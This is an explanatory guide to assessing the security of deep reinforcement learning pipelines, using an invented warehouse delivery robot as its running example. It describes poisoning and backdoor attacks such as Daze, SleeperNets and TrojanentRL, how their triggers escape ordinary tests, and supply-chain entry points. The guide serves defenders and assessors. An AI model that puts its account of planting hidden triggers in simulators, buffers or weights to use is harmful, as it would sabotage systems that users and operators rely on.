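# Assessing the security of the components in a deep reinforcement learning pipeline

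## The parts of a deep reinforcement learning pipeline and the ways they are attacked

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions from raw inputs, such as camera images. Engineers have applied it to games, robotics, autonomous driving, finance and the cooling of data centres. They usually build these systems from many ready-made parts. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) describes how people commonly take training code or a trained network from a public repository, add libraries and configuration files, and change as little as they can, because small changes to this kind of code often spoil the result. The pipeline is the whole chain from the first download to the working product, and a component is any reusable part of it, whether code, data, a model file, a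 training technique or infrastructure. Whoever controls one component may be able to decide what the finished product does, or to take over the machines that train it.

### A robot learns to deliver parcels

In an invented example, a small robot must carry parcels across a warehouse without hitting anything. Training it by trial and error on the real floor would wreck many robots, so its makers use a simulator, a program that receives the robot's actions and returns the next state. The *state* is the robot's situation at one moment: its position and speed, the distances measured by its depth camera, and the direction of the delivery point. The *actions* are forward, left, right and stop. After each action, the robot receives a *reward*, a number that the makers define. Here it is +10 for a delivery, −50 for a collision and −1 for any other step, to penalize delay. The *policy* is the trained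 network that maps the robot's observations to actions. Some policies output a single action; others output a probability for each action, and the program draws one.

Training aims at the sum of all the rewards still to come, which researchers call the return. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π*s*, write it as

$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k}$$

where $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps after time $t$, and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that delivers on its third step collects −1, −1 and +10, for a return of −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. A detour that delivers on the fifth step comes to only about 3.1. Chance plays a part in both the warehouse and the policy, so the learning algorithm tries to maximize the *expected return*, the average over many episodes (an episode being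 one attempt from start to finish). An attacker who can alter the states, the actions or the rewards in that calculation can alter what the robot learns.

A single step of training runs through most of the components. Suppose the simulated robot stands where two aisles cross.

1. The simulator outputs the state, including raw distances in millimetres.
2. A wrapper, which is code between environment and agent that alters observations, actions or rewards, scales the distances to lie between 0 and 1. It may also stack the last few camera frames, so that the network's input contains some information about movement.
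3. The policy turns these numbers into an action, say forward, and the simulator works out where the robot ends up.
4. A reward function computes the −1. This often happens outside the simulator. As Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, point out, common robotics simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet only take in actions and give back states, and the user's own code works out the reward.
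5. The program writes the state, action, reward and next state into the experience buffer, the store of records from which the agent learns.
6. Once the buffer holds enough records, the learning algorithm adjusts the weights of the network in the direction that should raise the expected return. Programmers call this an update.

How long a record stays in the buffer depends on the algorithm, and two algorithms recur throughout the security literature. The Deep Q-Network (DQN) learns to estimate the return that will follow each possible action, called its Q-value, and takes the action with the highest estimate. It stores old and new records in a replay buffer and trains on random batches of them, because consecutive records are too similar to make good training data. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy directly. It fills a rollout buffer with recent data from the current policy,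 makes several limited updates from that data, then discards it. A tampered record can therefore be reused many times in DQN, while in PPO it is used only for the updates from its own batch, though what the network learned from it stays in the weights.

### From the training machine to the warehouse

When the returns stop improving, the makers package the policy's weights and some descriptive data into one file, often a .pth or .zip file. They may install it on their own robots or upload it to a site such as Hugging Face, where another company downloads it, perhaps trains it a little further for its own warehouse, and deploys it.

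The simulator, the reward function and the buffer are normally not delivered with the trained policy, so an assessor who receives only the policy file cannot inspect the components that produced it. Vyas and colleagues call the earliest compromised stage the "point of infection". They place it at the moment when a hostile component joined the pipeline, even if the damage first appeared during training. This matters in practice because a team that finds a bad policy and retrains it with the same hostile buffer will reproduce the damage.

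An attacker can also tamper with a policy after an honest training run. In *Angel or Demon*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) study post-training injection, in which an adversary downloads a published policy, trains it further to add hidden behaviour, and republishes it. Vyas and colleagues demonstrate a variant that edits the weights directly instead of training the policy further. It requires no training data and takes minutes of computing time.

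### Four kinds of attack

The first attack leaves the policy as it is and disturbs its inputs once the robot is at work. Neural networks are prone to adversarial examples, inputs that differ so little from normal ones that a person would hardly notice, and that nevertheless change the network's output. Somebody might shine a laser pointer at the right patch of floor, and the robot turns into a shelf. Behzadan and Munir warn that this can force collisions even from an agent with a provably safe policy. The attacker may not need the robot's own network either, since an adversarial example for one network often works on another that learned from similar data. An inspection of the pipeline would turn up no tampering, because there was none. (The defences belong with the tests of disturbed observations, later on.)

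Poisoning, by contrast, is tampering with what the agent learns from during training. Its crudest aim is to make the policy perform badly, so that the robot gets lost, stalls or runs into things. Developers can usually detect this from ordinary performance scores, provided they measure them somewhere the attacker does not control.

In early 2017 two groups, Behzadan and Munir and Huang and colleagues, reported the first attacks on deep reinforcement learning. *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) describes an attack, now mostly of historical interest, on a DQN that was learning the video game Pong. The attacker could change pixels on the screen but not the score. The attacker first trained a second policy to lose at Pong. Then, while the target trained, the attacker altered each new screen just enough that a replica of the target's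 network gave its highest estimate to the action the losing policy would take. In a separate test, more than 70% of such alterations carried over from one network to another. A DQN learns partly from its own estimates of how good the next state is, so the false estimates fed back into its training, and its rewards soon fell below those of an undisturbed agent and stayed there. The experiment showed that an attacker could steer the learning itself by altering only the screen, but it covered one simple game against a mediocre opponent, whom the undisturbed agent beat only 51% of the time after about 16 hours of training.

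A backdoor is harder to notice. It is hidden behaviour that a policy shows only when a trigger is present, such as an input pattern or sequence of events chosen by the attacker. In TrojDRL, an early method, as described in *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024), the attacker inserts the trigger into a few of the training observations and changes the reward there to +1 if the agent takes the attacker's chosen action, called the target action, and to −1 otherwise. The agent learns this rule as it would any other regularity in its rewards, and still learns its proper task from the rest of the data. For the delivery robot, the trigger could be a coloured square on the floor and the target action "forward", whatever is in front of the robot.

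A square on the floor is a realistic trigger. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* introduces an attack called Daze, which works from inside a simulator without changing rewards, and tests it on two physical robots with depth cameras. One crosses an intersection and avoids another robot until the trigger appears, then accelerates and crashes. The other carries a ball to a table, but when the trigger is in view it turns sharply, crashes and drops the ball. The success rates of 92.3% and 93.2% come from simulated versions of these two tasks, while the evidence from real hardware consists of demonstrations and a plot of speeds from two runs. The attack does transfer to real robots, but how reliably is less clear. Triggers need not be visual. Ma and colleagues include one for a simulated lunar lander in which a force sensor reads zero, as though the left leg had not touched the ground.

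The fourth attack is on the computers. A library can contain hostile code that runs on installation, and a model file can contain code that runs when somebody opens it, a weakness called unsafe deserialization. Once running, the code can copy passwords and data or use the machine for other purposes. Vyas and colleagues cite cases from general machine-learning software, including torchtriton, a malicious package on the public Python repository that exploited the order in which an installer looks for packages. The robot might still drive perfectly, and then no test of its policy would reveal the attack. An attacker with this access can also plant a backdoor. The SleeperNets attack, for example, requires an intruder on the training machine who rewrites states and rewards after each episode.

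### How papers measure a backdoor

Three measures appear in nearly every paper on backdoors, under several names. The attack success rate (ASR) is how often the policy takes the target action when the trigger is present. Ma and colleagues compute

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\pi(\tilde{s}_i) = a^{\dagger}_i\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of times the trigger occurs, $\tilde{s}_i$ is the observation with the trigger in it, $a^{\dagger}_i$ is the target action, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *SleeperNets* takes another route: record a normal episode, add the trigger to every observation in it, and calculate the probability of the target action.

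When actions are continuous, such as the force on a wheel, they rarely match the target exactly, so researchers have to decide how close is close enough. Ma and colleagues allow a deviation of 0.05 in most tasks, while the Daze experiments use a tolerance of 0.2, so the percentages in the two papers are not directly comparable. An ASR also needs a baseline, because a robot that picks at random among four actions takes the target action a quarter of the time even without a backdoor.

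Benign task performance (BTP) is how well a backdoored policy does its ordinary task when no trigger is present. Ma and colleagues put it on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{BTP} = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\bar{R} - B_l}{B_u - B_l},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the policy's average score per episode, $B_l$ is the score of a policy that acts at random, and $B_u$ is a target score. The "clip" function moves any value outside the range to the nearest end of it. Other papers measure something similar differently.

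| Name | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Benign task performance | Ma and colleagues | Score without the trigger, on a scale from random play to a target |
| Benign return | Rathbun and colleagues, on Daze | The raw return without the trigger |
| Benign return ratio | Rathbun and colleagues, on SleeperNets | Return of the poisoned agent divided by that of a clean one, capped at 100% |
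| Clean data accuracy | Vyas and colleagues | Performance without the trigger, relative to a clean policy |
| Attack effectiveness rate | Vyas and colleagues | Average drop in return when the trigger appears |

The choice of formula can make a policy look better. If random driving earns the delivery robot −40 per episode, a clean policy earns 6 (also the target), and a backdoored one earns 5, then the backdoored policy's BTP is 45/46, or about 0.98, while its benign return ratio is 83%. Return ratios fail when scores are negative. In the Daze experiments, clean agents averaged −5.4 on Reacher, a robotic-arm task. An agent twice as bad would have a ratio of 200%, which the cap would reduce to a perfect 100%.

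The attack effectiveness rate measures how much harm the hijacked actions do, which ASR does not. In the tests by Vyas and colleagues on the Atari game Q*bert, TrojDRL achieved an ASR of 32.87%, but the score dropped by 75.35%. An attack with a modest ASR can therefore still do serious damage where a few wrong moves are enough to ruin an episode.

The poisoning rate, called the "poisoning budget" in *SleeperNets*, is the share of training steps or data that the attacker alters. Published rates are small. Ma and colleagues cap theirs at 0.4%, which is 4,000 steps in a run of a million. *SleeperNets* reports rates as low as 0.0006% in a Bitcoin trading task, or six steps in a million, achieved by poisoning only while the attack success rate was below 100%. Papers also differ in which steps they count as altered. In the Atari experiments with Daze, the stated rate of 0.3% covers only the steps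 that show the trigger. In up to another 0.23% of steps, the attack replaces the agent's actions with random ones to punish it for ignoring the trigger.

### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

Ma and colleagues report scores for a backdoored policy in CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. With the backdoor inactive the policy averages 497.89 points per episode. With the backdoor active it averages 8.21, which is worse than the 18.32 of a policy that acts at random. If $p$ is the share of test episodes in which the trigger appears, a tester should expect an average of

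$$(1-p)\times 497.89 + p\times 8.21$$

In an ordinary test $p$ is zero, so the second term drops out and the result is 497.89 whether the triggered score is 8.21 or 400. Running more episodes of the same kind gives a more precise estimate of the untriggered score but no information about the triggered one.

Occasional accidental appearances of the trigger don't help a tester much either. If one episode in a thousand is triggered, the average becomes 497.40, a difference of half a point that a tester would probably attribute to chance. If the trigger occurs naturally in one episode out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of never including it. Attackers can also use a trigger that never occurs in the normal task, which makes $p$ exactly zero. The theory behind both SleeperNets and Daze assumes such a trigger, and under their assumptions the best policy for the poisoned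 training environment is also the best policy for the unpoisoned one. In theory, then, the backdoor does not reduce ordinary performance.

The measurements mostly support this. In Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot learns to hop, agents with the Daze backdoor took the target action in 94.1% of triggered states and averaged a benign return of 2,321.5, against 2,085.4 for clean agents. The difference is within the spread between training runs, so it doesn't show that the backdoor improved the agents, but a tester comparing scores would have had no reason to prefer the clean ones. Some attacks do lower the benign return. In the intersection task, an adaptation of SleeperNets to continuous actions reached an ASR of 99.8% but cut the average benign return from 238.4 to 158.6. A poor score in an ordinary test is therefore worth investigating as a possible sign of tampering, although agents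 that have been tampered with can also score well.

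## Listing the components and finding what existing evaluations leave out

A tampered policy can score as well as a clean one, so an assessor also has to list and examine every component that could have influenced the policy or the machines that trained it. Making this list is tedious, mainly because many components get included without anyone choosing them. The malicious torchtriton package, for instance, reached people who had installed an experimental build of PyTorch, a popular deep-learning library, and a team that listed only PyTorch would have missed it.

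### What to write down about each component

The inventory needs six entries per component:

- Origin: the exact address from which the team got it, and who publishes there.
- Version: a release number helps, but somebody can replace a file and keep the number. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, changes whenever the contents do.
- Who can change it: the team's engineers, outside maintainers, cloud administrators, automatic update services.
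- What it can read: observations, rewards, weights, but also passwords and other files on the same machine.
- What it can write: states, actions, rewards, stored records, weights or files.
- When it runs: on installation, during training, during packaging or on the finished robot.

In the entries for reading and writing, the team should record both what the component does in normal operation and what hostile code inside it could do, which is often far more. A Python library normally runs inside the training program with all of that program's permissions. An experience buffer doesn't need access to the network's weights or the password file, but a compromised one can reach both unless the team runs it separately with fewer permissions.

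The delivery robot's inventory might look like this. The details are invented, and the reading and writing columns cover only normal operation.

| Component | Origin and version | Who can change it | Reads | Writes | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Public project, fixed release with hash | Its maintainers | Actions | States | Training |
| Wrapper | Copied from an online tutorial, no version | Any engineer; before that, the tutorial's author | Observations, actions, rewards | Observations, actions, rewards | Training; the scaling code also on the robot |
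| Reward function | In-house, with a change log | Three engineers | States, actions | Rewards | Training |
| PPO library with rollout buffer | Public package, newest release at each installation | Its maintainers | Observations, actions, rewards, weights | Stored records, weights | Training |
| Starting policy | Hugging Face, downloaded by name | The uploader | Observations | Actions, initial weights | Training |
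| Training cluster | Rented | The cloud company, the makers' administrators | All of the above | All of the above | Training, packaging |
| Packaging script | In-house | Any engineer | Weights | The policy file | After training |
| Camera driver | Camera manufacturer, automatic updates | The manufacturer | Raw images | Observations | On the robot |

Some problems are immediately visible. Nobody knows which version of the wrapper the robot trained with. Two training runs a week apart may use different releases of the PPO library. The uploader can replace the starting policy under the same name, and the makers would not notice because they kept no hash.

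Other problems show up only when you read down a column. Four components can change the reward before the network learns from it: the reward function, the wrapper, the library and the cluster. A team that carefully reviews its own reward function has checked only one of them. The wrapper is also easy to overlook in the last column, but its scaling code has to go to the warehouse with the network, which takes scaled distances as input.

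### From an inventory row to a threat model

A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they want, and what they can read or change. The inventory covers who the attacker is and what they can read or change. To describe what the attacker wants, Behzadan and Munir use the three standard goals of computer security. *Confidentiality* means that outsiders can't learn the reward function, the training method or the policy. *Integrity* means that the agent learns and does what its designer intended. *Availability* means that the agent can train or act when needed. An attacker might violate these goals, respectively, by copying the robot's policy for a competitor, making the robot crash at a coloured square, or keeping training from converging.

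To find out where an attacker could come in, Vyas and colleagues borrow the stages of a supply chain from SLSA, a framework for threats to software supply chains. They speak of five stages but describe six:

1. Source: the makers download training code or a trained policy from a public repository.
2. Components: they add libraries, wrappers and configuration files.
3. Entity: some person or organization puts the pieces together. It may be the makers themselves, a contributor under a pseudonym, or a company that sells training as a service.
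4. Build: the training run produces the weights.
5. Packaging: a script turns the weights into the policy file.
6. Deployment: the policy goes into a simulated or real warehouse, and later updates reach it there.

The entity is an odd stage because it is a party rather than a step. It is still worth keeping because the team then has to name people and accounts.

In the case of the wrapper, the attacker is the tutorial's author, who wants robots to drive forward whenever a coloured square is in view. The author's code can alter observations and rewards during training. The author has never seen the warehouse, cannot log in to the cluster, and needs somebody to put a square on the floor later. The infection happened at the component stage, on the day an engineer copied the code. A clean-up must start from that date, first replacing the wrapper and then discarding every policy trained with it,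 including any that the makers have since reused as a starting point.

The starting policy leads to a different threat model. The infection happens at the source, and the attacker may have no influence over the later training run. The makers could keep all their code but would have to discard the downloaded weights and whatever they trained from them. If the attacker is instead a cloud administrator, the infection happens at the build stage and the attacker can change nearly everything, so the makers would need to retrain on other machines.

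It helps to write down what each attacker *cannot* do. Otherwise, every check seems justified for every component, and the team can't decide which to run. The threat model should also include how the trigger will reach the deployed robot, because the person who can plant a backdoor may not be the one who can set it off.

### What NIST and MITRE provide

Two public catalogues can help a team notice threats it would not have thought of, though neither is organized around reinforcement learning.

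*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, divides the field into predictive and generative AI. The predictive part defines reinforcement learning in a clause, in a list of learning methods that also includes federated and unsupervised learning. It states that data poisoning applies to all of these methods, so the taxonomy covers the delivery robot in principle. The taxonomy lists six attacker capabilities: training data control, model control, test data control, source code control, query access to the model, and a limit on control over labels.

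Some rows of the inventory fit easily into the categories that Vassilev and colleagues define. A hostile starting policy is a case of model control, and a hostile PPO library is a case of source code control, which includes third-party libraries. The label category has no obvious use here, because a reward function is not a set of labels. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the underlying platform to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies, so a team that worked only from their document could overlook the training cluster, which has more access than any other component.

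The simulator doesn't fit neatly into NIST's taxonomy, which describes training data control as inserting or modifying samples. That suggests a dataset that exists before training begins, but the robot generates its data as it acts. Behzadan and Munir explained in 2018 that defenders of ordinary supervised learning detect poisoning by looking for shifts in an otherwise fixed data distribution, whereas a reinforcement learner's data shift anyway because it explores. A team can use NIST's heading of "poisoning" to describe a threat to the simulator, but shouldn't assume that defences developed for fixed datasets will work there.

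The NIST document by Vassilev and colleagues also has an index of attacks at the front. For predictive AI, the index lists only model poisoning under its supply-chain heading. Since June 2025, NIST's web page for the document has carried a notice of an error on the page where the index begins, so anyone who copies the list should check it against the corrections.

The other catalogue is *ATLAS* (2020), which the American research organization MITRE still updates. Its July 2026 release lists 16 *tactics*, which are an attacker's aims during an intrusion, along with specific techniques for achieving them. None of the 16 definitions mentions rewards, simulators or reinforcement learning, but they are general enough to apply. If the newest release of the PPO library is malicious, installing it gives the attacker *initial access* and *execution*. The attacker can then search for stored passwords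 (*credential access*) and move to other systems (*lateral movement*). MITRE lists model registries, experiment trackers and training pipelines among the likely destinations. Leaving behind a poisoned dataset or an altered policy gives the attacker *persistence*, and the crash in the warehouse is the *impact*.

This covers what NIST's taxonomy leaves out, because it follows the attacker across the computers as well as through the learning process. MITRE's *AI Supply Chain Compromise* lists hardware, data and its annotations, the AI software stack and the model as possible targets, and notes that an attacker sometimes needs further access to complete the attack. A simulator belongs under both software and data, because it is software that produces the data.

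ATLAS grades the maturity of techniques as "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized". Gathering public models, datasets and configuration files, for instance, has the highest grade. But ATLAS has few complete case studies for a catalogue that covers all AI. The security company Trend Micro counted only 31 accepted since 2020 when it announced its own, an attack on an AI development pipeline through cloud and container software, which it called the first of that kind. Trend Micro had an interest in making its contribution sound rare, but the count is easy to check.

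### How much access the published attacks assume

Once assessors know what each attacker could change, they can compare that with what researchers have tried. Vyas and colleagues tabulate seven backdoor attacks by point of entry and by what the attacker modifies. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) also tabulates seven, by access to the victim's observations, rewards and policy and to an opponent's actions. Only TrojDRL and BackdooRL are in both tables. In the comparison below, the first seven rows come from Vyas and colleagues and the last from Liu, Cullen and colleagues.

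| Attack | Where the attacker gets in | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|
| SleeperNets | Training run | States, rewards |
| Q-Incept | Training run | States, actions, rewards |
| TrojDRL | Training run | States, rewards, in some versions actions |
| BadRL | Training run | States, rewards, in some versions actions |
| BackdooRL | Training run | Actions |
| TrojanentRL | Rollout buffer | States, actions, rewards |
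| InfrectroRL | Source or packaging | States, actions |
| SCAB | Third-party agent used in training | Only that agent's own actions |

The five earlier attacks in the table by Vyas and colleagues all begin inside the training run. Vyas and colleagues add two of their own: TrojanentRL, a hostile rollout buffer, and InfrectroRL, which directly edits a finished policy's weights. They say both need much less privilege than the earlier attacks. For TrojanentRL, this is true only of gaining access, because the attacker needs to get one library accepted and never has to enter the victim's computers. Once running, the buffer changes states, actions and rewards, which is as many things as Q-Incept changes and more than SleeperNets does. The inventory therefore lists who can change a component separately from what the component can write, since a library from a stranger may give an attacker both easy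 entry and wide powers.

The table by Liu and colleagues separates training from testing, unlike the other table. This separation exposes a second requirement that is easy to forget. A TrojDRL attacker must alter what the victim sees during training and again later, when the trigger has to appear. Vassilev and colleagues observe the same about machine learning in general, and call backdoors the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. In a warehouse, making the trigger appear may be the easy part, since any visitor can drop a coloured square to serve as one.

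Liu and colleagues object that the earlier work assumes an attacker who can read and write the victim's observations, rewards or policy. Someone with that much access would not need an attack, just as someone who already controls a robot has no reason to hide a trigger in it.

The objection holds for an attacker who can overwrite the deployed robot's software at any time, since that person gains little from a backdoor. It is weaker for attackers whose access ends before deployment. A contractor who trains the policy and hands it over may never enter the warehouse, and a plainly bad policy would fail the buyer's tests. A backdoor is one of the few ways for this contractor to keep some control after the handover. Liu and colleagues reply that outsourcing the whole training job still gives away a great deal of access. That is true, but companies give it away voluntarily, by contract. Whether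 the early attacks are realistic for a given pipeline therefore depends on whether anyone outside the team can change the training run, which the inventory records.

More generally, shared components give an attacker influence without any such access. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a third-party agent taught its training partner a backdoor using only legal moves. The Daze attack worked from a simulator without touching the rewards. Liu and colleagues note that pre-trained models have been downloaded from Hugging Face more than 2.6 billion times. Policies are probably a small part of that total, which covers all kinds of models, but it shows how common it has become to run a stranger's network.

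The early attacks also remain useful for testing. If a detection method misses a backdoor planted by an attacker with full control, that failure is informative regardless of how the attacker gained access. But the attacks are a poor guide to where to look, because reproducing all five tests only one stage of the pipeline.

### Where the survey categories run out

Teams often plan an evaluation from a survey and tend to use its categories as the headings of the test plan. Two surveys seven years apart show what those categories leave out.

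Behzadan and Munir list five parts of an agent that an attacker could target: the environment, the sensors, the reward signal, the experience memory and the actuators. This is fairly close to a list of components, but their table of published attacks has columns only for observation, state and reward, which leaves out the experience memory and the actuators. Three of the table's 12 cells are empty, all of them for attacks during training. The other training cells hold one paper each, whereas five papers cover attacks on a trained policy's observations by someone who knows the network.

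Sorting by signal can also hide where the tampering happens. One paper in the reward column, by Han and colleagues, studies a learner that defends a computer network. The attacker waits until the learner draws a batch of past experiences for training, then flips the sign of the rewards that matter most to the update. A review of the reward function's code would have found nothing, because the function worked correctly and the attacker changed the rewards after they had come out of storage.

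In *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) concentrate on work from 2021 to 2025 and divide attacks into four classes by target: the state space, the reward function, the action space and the model space. They mark 14 of the 24 entries in their summary table as attacks on states, eight on rewards, six on actions and four on the model, with some entries in several classes. These counts are rough because they describe at least two of the entries as methods for improving learning, not attacks.

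Wu and colleagues define the model class as altering a model's structure, parameters or weights, which seems to cover a tampered policy file. But the three papers they describe under that heading are all about imitating a policy by observing or querying it, in order to steal it or to prepare adversarial examples. None includes an experiment on planting a backdoor by editing weights, so the heading is not evidence that such tampering has been tested.

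The survey has no class for wrappers, experience buffers, libraries, packaging or computing clusters. Its five classes of defence are adversarial training, competitive training, robust learning, adversarial detection and defensive distillation. These concern how the policy learns and copes with bad inputs. They don't include checking a hash or running an untrusted library with fewer permissions.

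Such categories make sense because states, actions and rewards are the terms of the mathematics, and an attack defined in those terms applies to any pipeline that produces them. A researcher can prove something about poisoned rewards without knowing which piece of software altered them, but an assessor has to find that software. Other surveys, such as *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), which sorts more than 80 papers, may divide the field differently, so it helps to check any survey against the inventory before using it as a plan.

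### A table of what has evidence behind it

The last step is to compare the components with the evidence in the table below. The surveys column gives Behzadan and Munir's category first and Wu and colleagues' second. A dash means that the works discussed so far contain no example.

| Component | Attack experiments | Defences tested against them | Survey categories | Real incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
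| Sensors | Many; among the most studied | Several, including adversarial training | Sensors; state space | – |
| Actuators | Altered actions in simulated control tasks | – | Actuator; action space | – |
| Simulator | Daze; altered dynamics in grid worlds | – | Environment; state space | – |
| Third-party agent | SCAB | – | None; none | – |
| Wrapper | – | – | None; none | – |
| Reward function or reward model | Flipped, delayed and falsified rewards; poisoned human preferences | Timestamp checks, which did not stop attacks with delayed rewards | Reward signal; reward function | – |
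| Experience buffer | TrojanentRL; flipped rewards in sampled batches | None for TrojanentRL | Experience memory, but not in the table of attacks; none | – |
| Training technique | Backdoors under different techniques, by Ma and colleagues | – | None; none | – |
| Policy file | InfrectroRL; post-training injection by Ma and colleagues | Two backdoor defences, both of which InfrectroRL evaded | None; model space | AIJacking |
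| Libraries | TrojanentRL, through the buffer | – | None; none | torchtriton; CVE-2024-3094 |
| Training cluster | SleeperNets and others, which presuppose the break-in | – | None; none | Attacks on Ray, software that spreads computing jobs over many machines |

Vyas and colleagues cite the three incidents in the rows for policy files and libraries. AIJacking exploits the renaming of accounts on Hugging Face. CVE-2024-3094 is a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, that let an attacker run code remotely. None of the three involved reinforcement learning, but they belong in the table because a reinforcement-learning pipeline uses the same repositories and installs the same kinds of package. They are evidence of how an attacker could get into a pipeline, but not of what the attacker would do to a policy once inside.

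Vyas and colleagues call TrojanentRL robust against every backdoor defence that relies on retraining. They base this claim on an argument that assumes the defender retrains with the same malicious buffer, so it does not cover the obvious countermeasure of retraining with a buffer from another source.

A dash doesn't show whether a component is safe. Researchers may have tried an attack that failed and not published it, or they may have recorded the attack under another name. For example, Behzadan and Munir's early attack on Pong altered the screen between the game and the agent, where a wrapper sits, but researchers classify it as an attack on observations. Perhaps the most common reason for a dash is that nobody has tried an attack. A wrapper can alter observations, actions and rewards, which is all the access that SleeperNets or TrojDRL needs, so its row of dashes is not a good reason to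 assess it last.

The filled cells also need caution. Experiments show that an attack is possible under the conditions tested, whereas incidents show that someone carried it out, or at least that the opportunity existed outside a laboratory. The two kinds of evidence hardly overlap here, because researchers have studied sensors most and the incidents all involve ordinary software (package installers, model repositories and clusters). A team with only a few days would do well to start with hashes, accounts and permissions, which take little work and address attacks that have already happened.

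The delivery robot's makers can add another column to their inventory for what they checked themselves. For now, the honest entry for the wrapper is "not tested". "No known vulnerabilities" would also be literally true, but a reader would probably assume that somebody had looked for some.

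## Checking simulators, environments and third-party agents

A hostile simulator can have accurate physics. Daze, an attack that Rathbun and colleagues hide inside a simulator, plants a backdoor by changing which action the simulator carries out, something every simulator controls. Earlier attacks such as TrojDRL and SleeperNets change rewards instead, which is difficult for a simulator's developers. They never see the delivery robot's reward function, which runs in the makers' own code, and they can't know whether a customer is training a delivery robot or a walking one.

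### How Daze teaches a backdoor without changing rewards

Most steps in a Daze simulator are honest. The dishonest ones follow a routine, which in the warehouse would go like this:

1. At a small, random share of steps, the simulator adds the trigger to the view it returns, so that the robot's camera shows a coloured square on the floor.
2. The robot picks an action. The simulator compares it with the attacker's target action, "forward".
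3. If the robot picked "forward", the simulator leaves everything where it is and returns the same view without the square. The robot carries on as though the square had never been there.
4. If the robot picked anything else, it loses control of its moves for a while. The simulator ignores its choices, carries out random actions and adds a disturbance, such as noise, to what the robot sees. Then the robot gets control back.

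Rathbun and colleagues call the robot "dazed" while it has no control. Suppose the square appears when a shelf stands directly in front of the robot. The expected returns, assuming normal driving afterwards, are 5 for turning left, 3.5 for stopping, 1.5 for turning right and −50 for driving forward into the shelf. A random action has an expected return of −10, the average of the four, and several random actions in a row will usually be worse. If the robot picks "forward" instead, it receives the usual −1 for the step, gets its normal view back and turns left, for a return of −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5. The robot therefore learns to pick "forward" whenever it sees the square, even with a shelf in the way. This does no harm in training because the simulator never carries out the move, but in the real warehouse the motors drive the robot into the shelf.

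The makers' own reward function produces every reward in this example, and the rewards are all correct because the robot did hit the simulated shelf. The checks on experience buffers cover attacks that change rewards or stored data.

### What the theorems guarantee

The attack depends on random action being a punishment. Rathbun and colleagues call a policy $\pi$ "reasonable" if, in every state $s$,

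$$V_\pi(s) > \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} Q_\pi(s,a)$$

Here $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from following policy $\pi$ from state $s$, $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$, and $|A|$ is the number of actions. The assumption is that for every policy that fails this test, some reasonable policy does better in every state. In other words, acting at random is never part of the best way to do the task.

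Few practical tasks badly violate this assumption. It fails where a robot has two equally short routes to its goal, since choosing between them at random may lose nothing. Rathbun and colleagues argue that the attack should still work in such cases, as long as the dazed robot has some chance of reaching a place where random moves do hurt its performance.

Two theorems follow from the assumption. Any policy that is optimal in the altered simulator takes the target action in every triggered state, and any such policy is also optimal for the original task in ordinary states. This is bad for a defender, because more training and better algorithms bring the policy closer to both results. The theorems don't predict how often the backdoor will work after a real training run, which seldom finds an optimal policy. They also apply to a slightly idealized attack, in which the robot loses nothing by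 obeying the trigger. In the working version it loses one step, so the incentive to obey would be weaker in a task where losing a single step matters a great deal.

### Results in simulation and on two robots

The results below are averages over five training runs of agents trained with PPO. "Triggered" and "dazed" are shares of all training steps. The last column compares the benign return of agents trained under Daze with that of clean agents.

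| Task | Triggered | Dazed | ASR, Daze | ASR, TrojDRL | ASR, SleeperNets | Benign return, Daze / clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (MuJoCo) | 1.0% | 2.0% | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% | 1,627.8 / 1,736.3 |
| Hopper (MuJoCo) | 1.0% | 0.3% | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% | 2,321.5 / 2,085.4 |
| Reacher (MuJoCo) | 1.0% | 0.19% | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0.0% | −5.1 / −5.4 |
| Intersection (simulated) | 1.0% | 2.3% | 92.3% | 65.5% | 99.8% | 226.7 / 238.4 |
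| Waiter (simulated) | 1.0% | 1.7% | 93.2% | 5.4% | 74.5% | 392.7 / 441.3 |
| Q*bert (Atari) | 0.3% | 0.12% | 99.3% | 88.2% | 100.0% | 18,052 / 17,322 |
| Frogger (Atari) | 0.3% | 0.23% | 99.9% | 95.7% | 100.0% | 479.8 / 380.4 |
| Pacman (Atari) | 0.3% | 0.18% | 99.4% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 591.8 / 628.7 |
| Breakout (Atari) | 0.3% | 0.19% | 97.6% | 98.5% | 100.0% | 465.6 / 476.5 |

Daze does far better than the older attacks on the MuJoCo tasks, but the comparison isn't quite fair. TrojDRL and SleeperNets were designed for discrete actions, and Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt both to continuous ones. On Atari, which required no adaptation, SleeperNets scored 100% throughout. More importantly, Daze comes close to this score without any access to rewards.

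The MuJoCo trigger was also artificial, an extra number added to the end of each observation. A team would have a fair chance of noticing it by comparing the length of its observations with the simulator's documentation. In the Atari games, the trigger was a small checkerboard in a corner of the screen.

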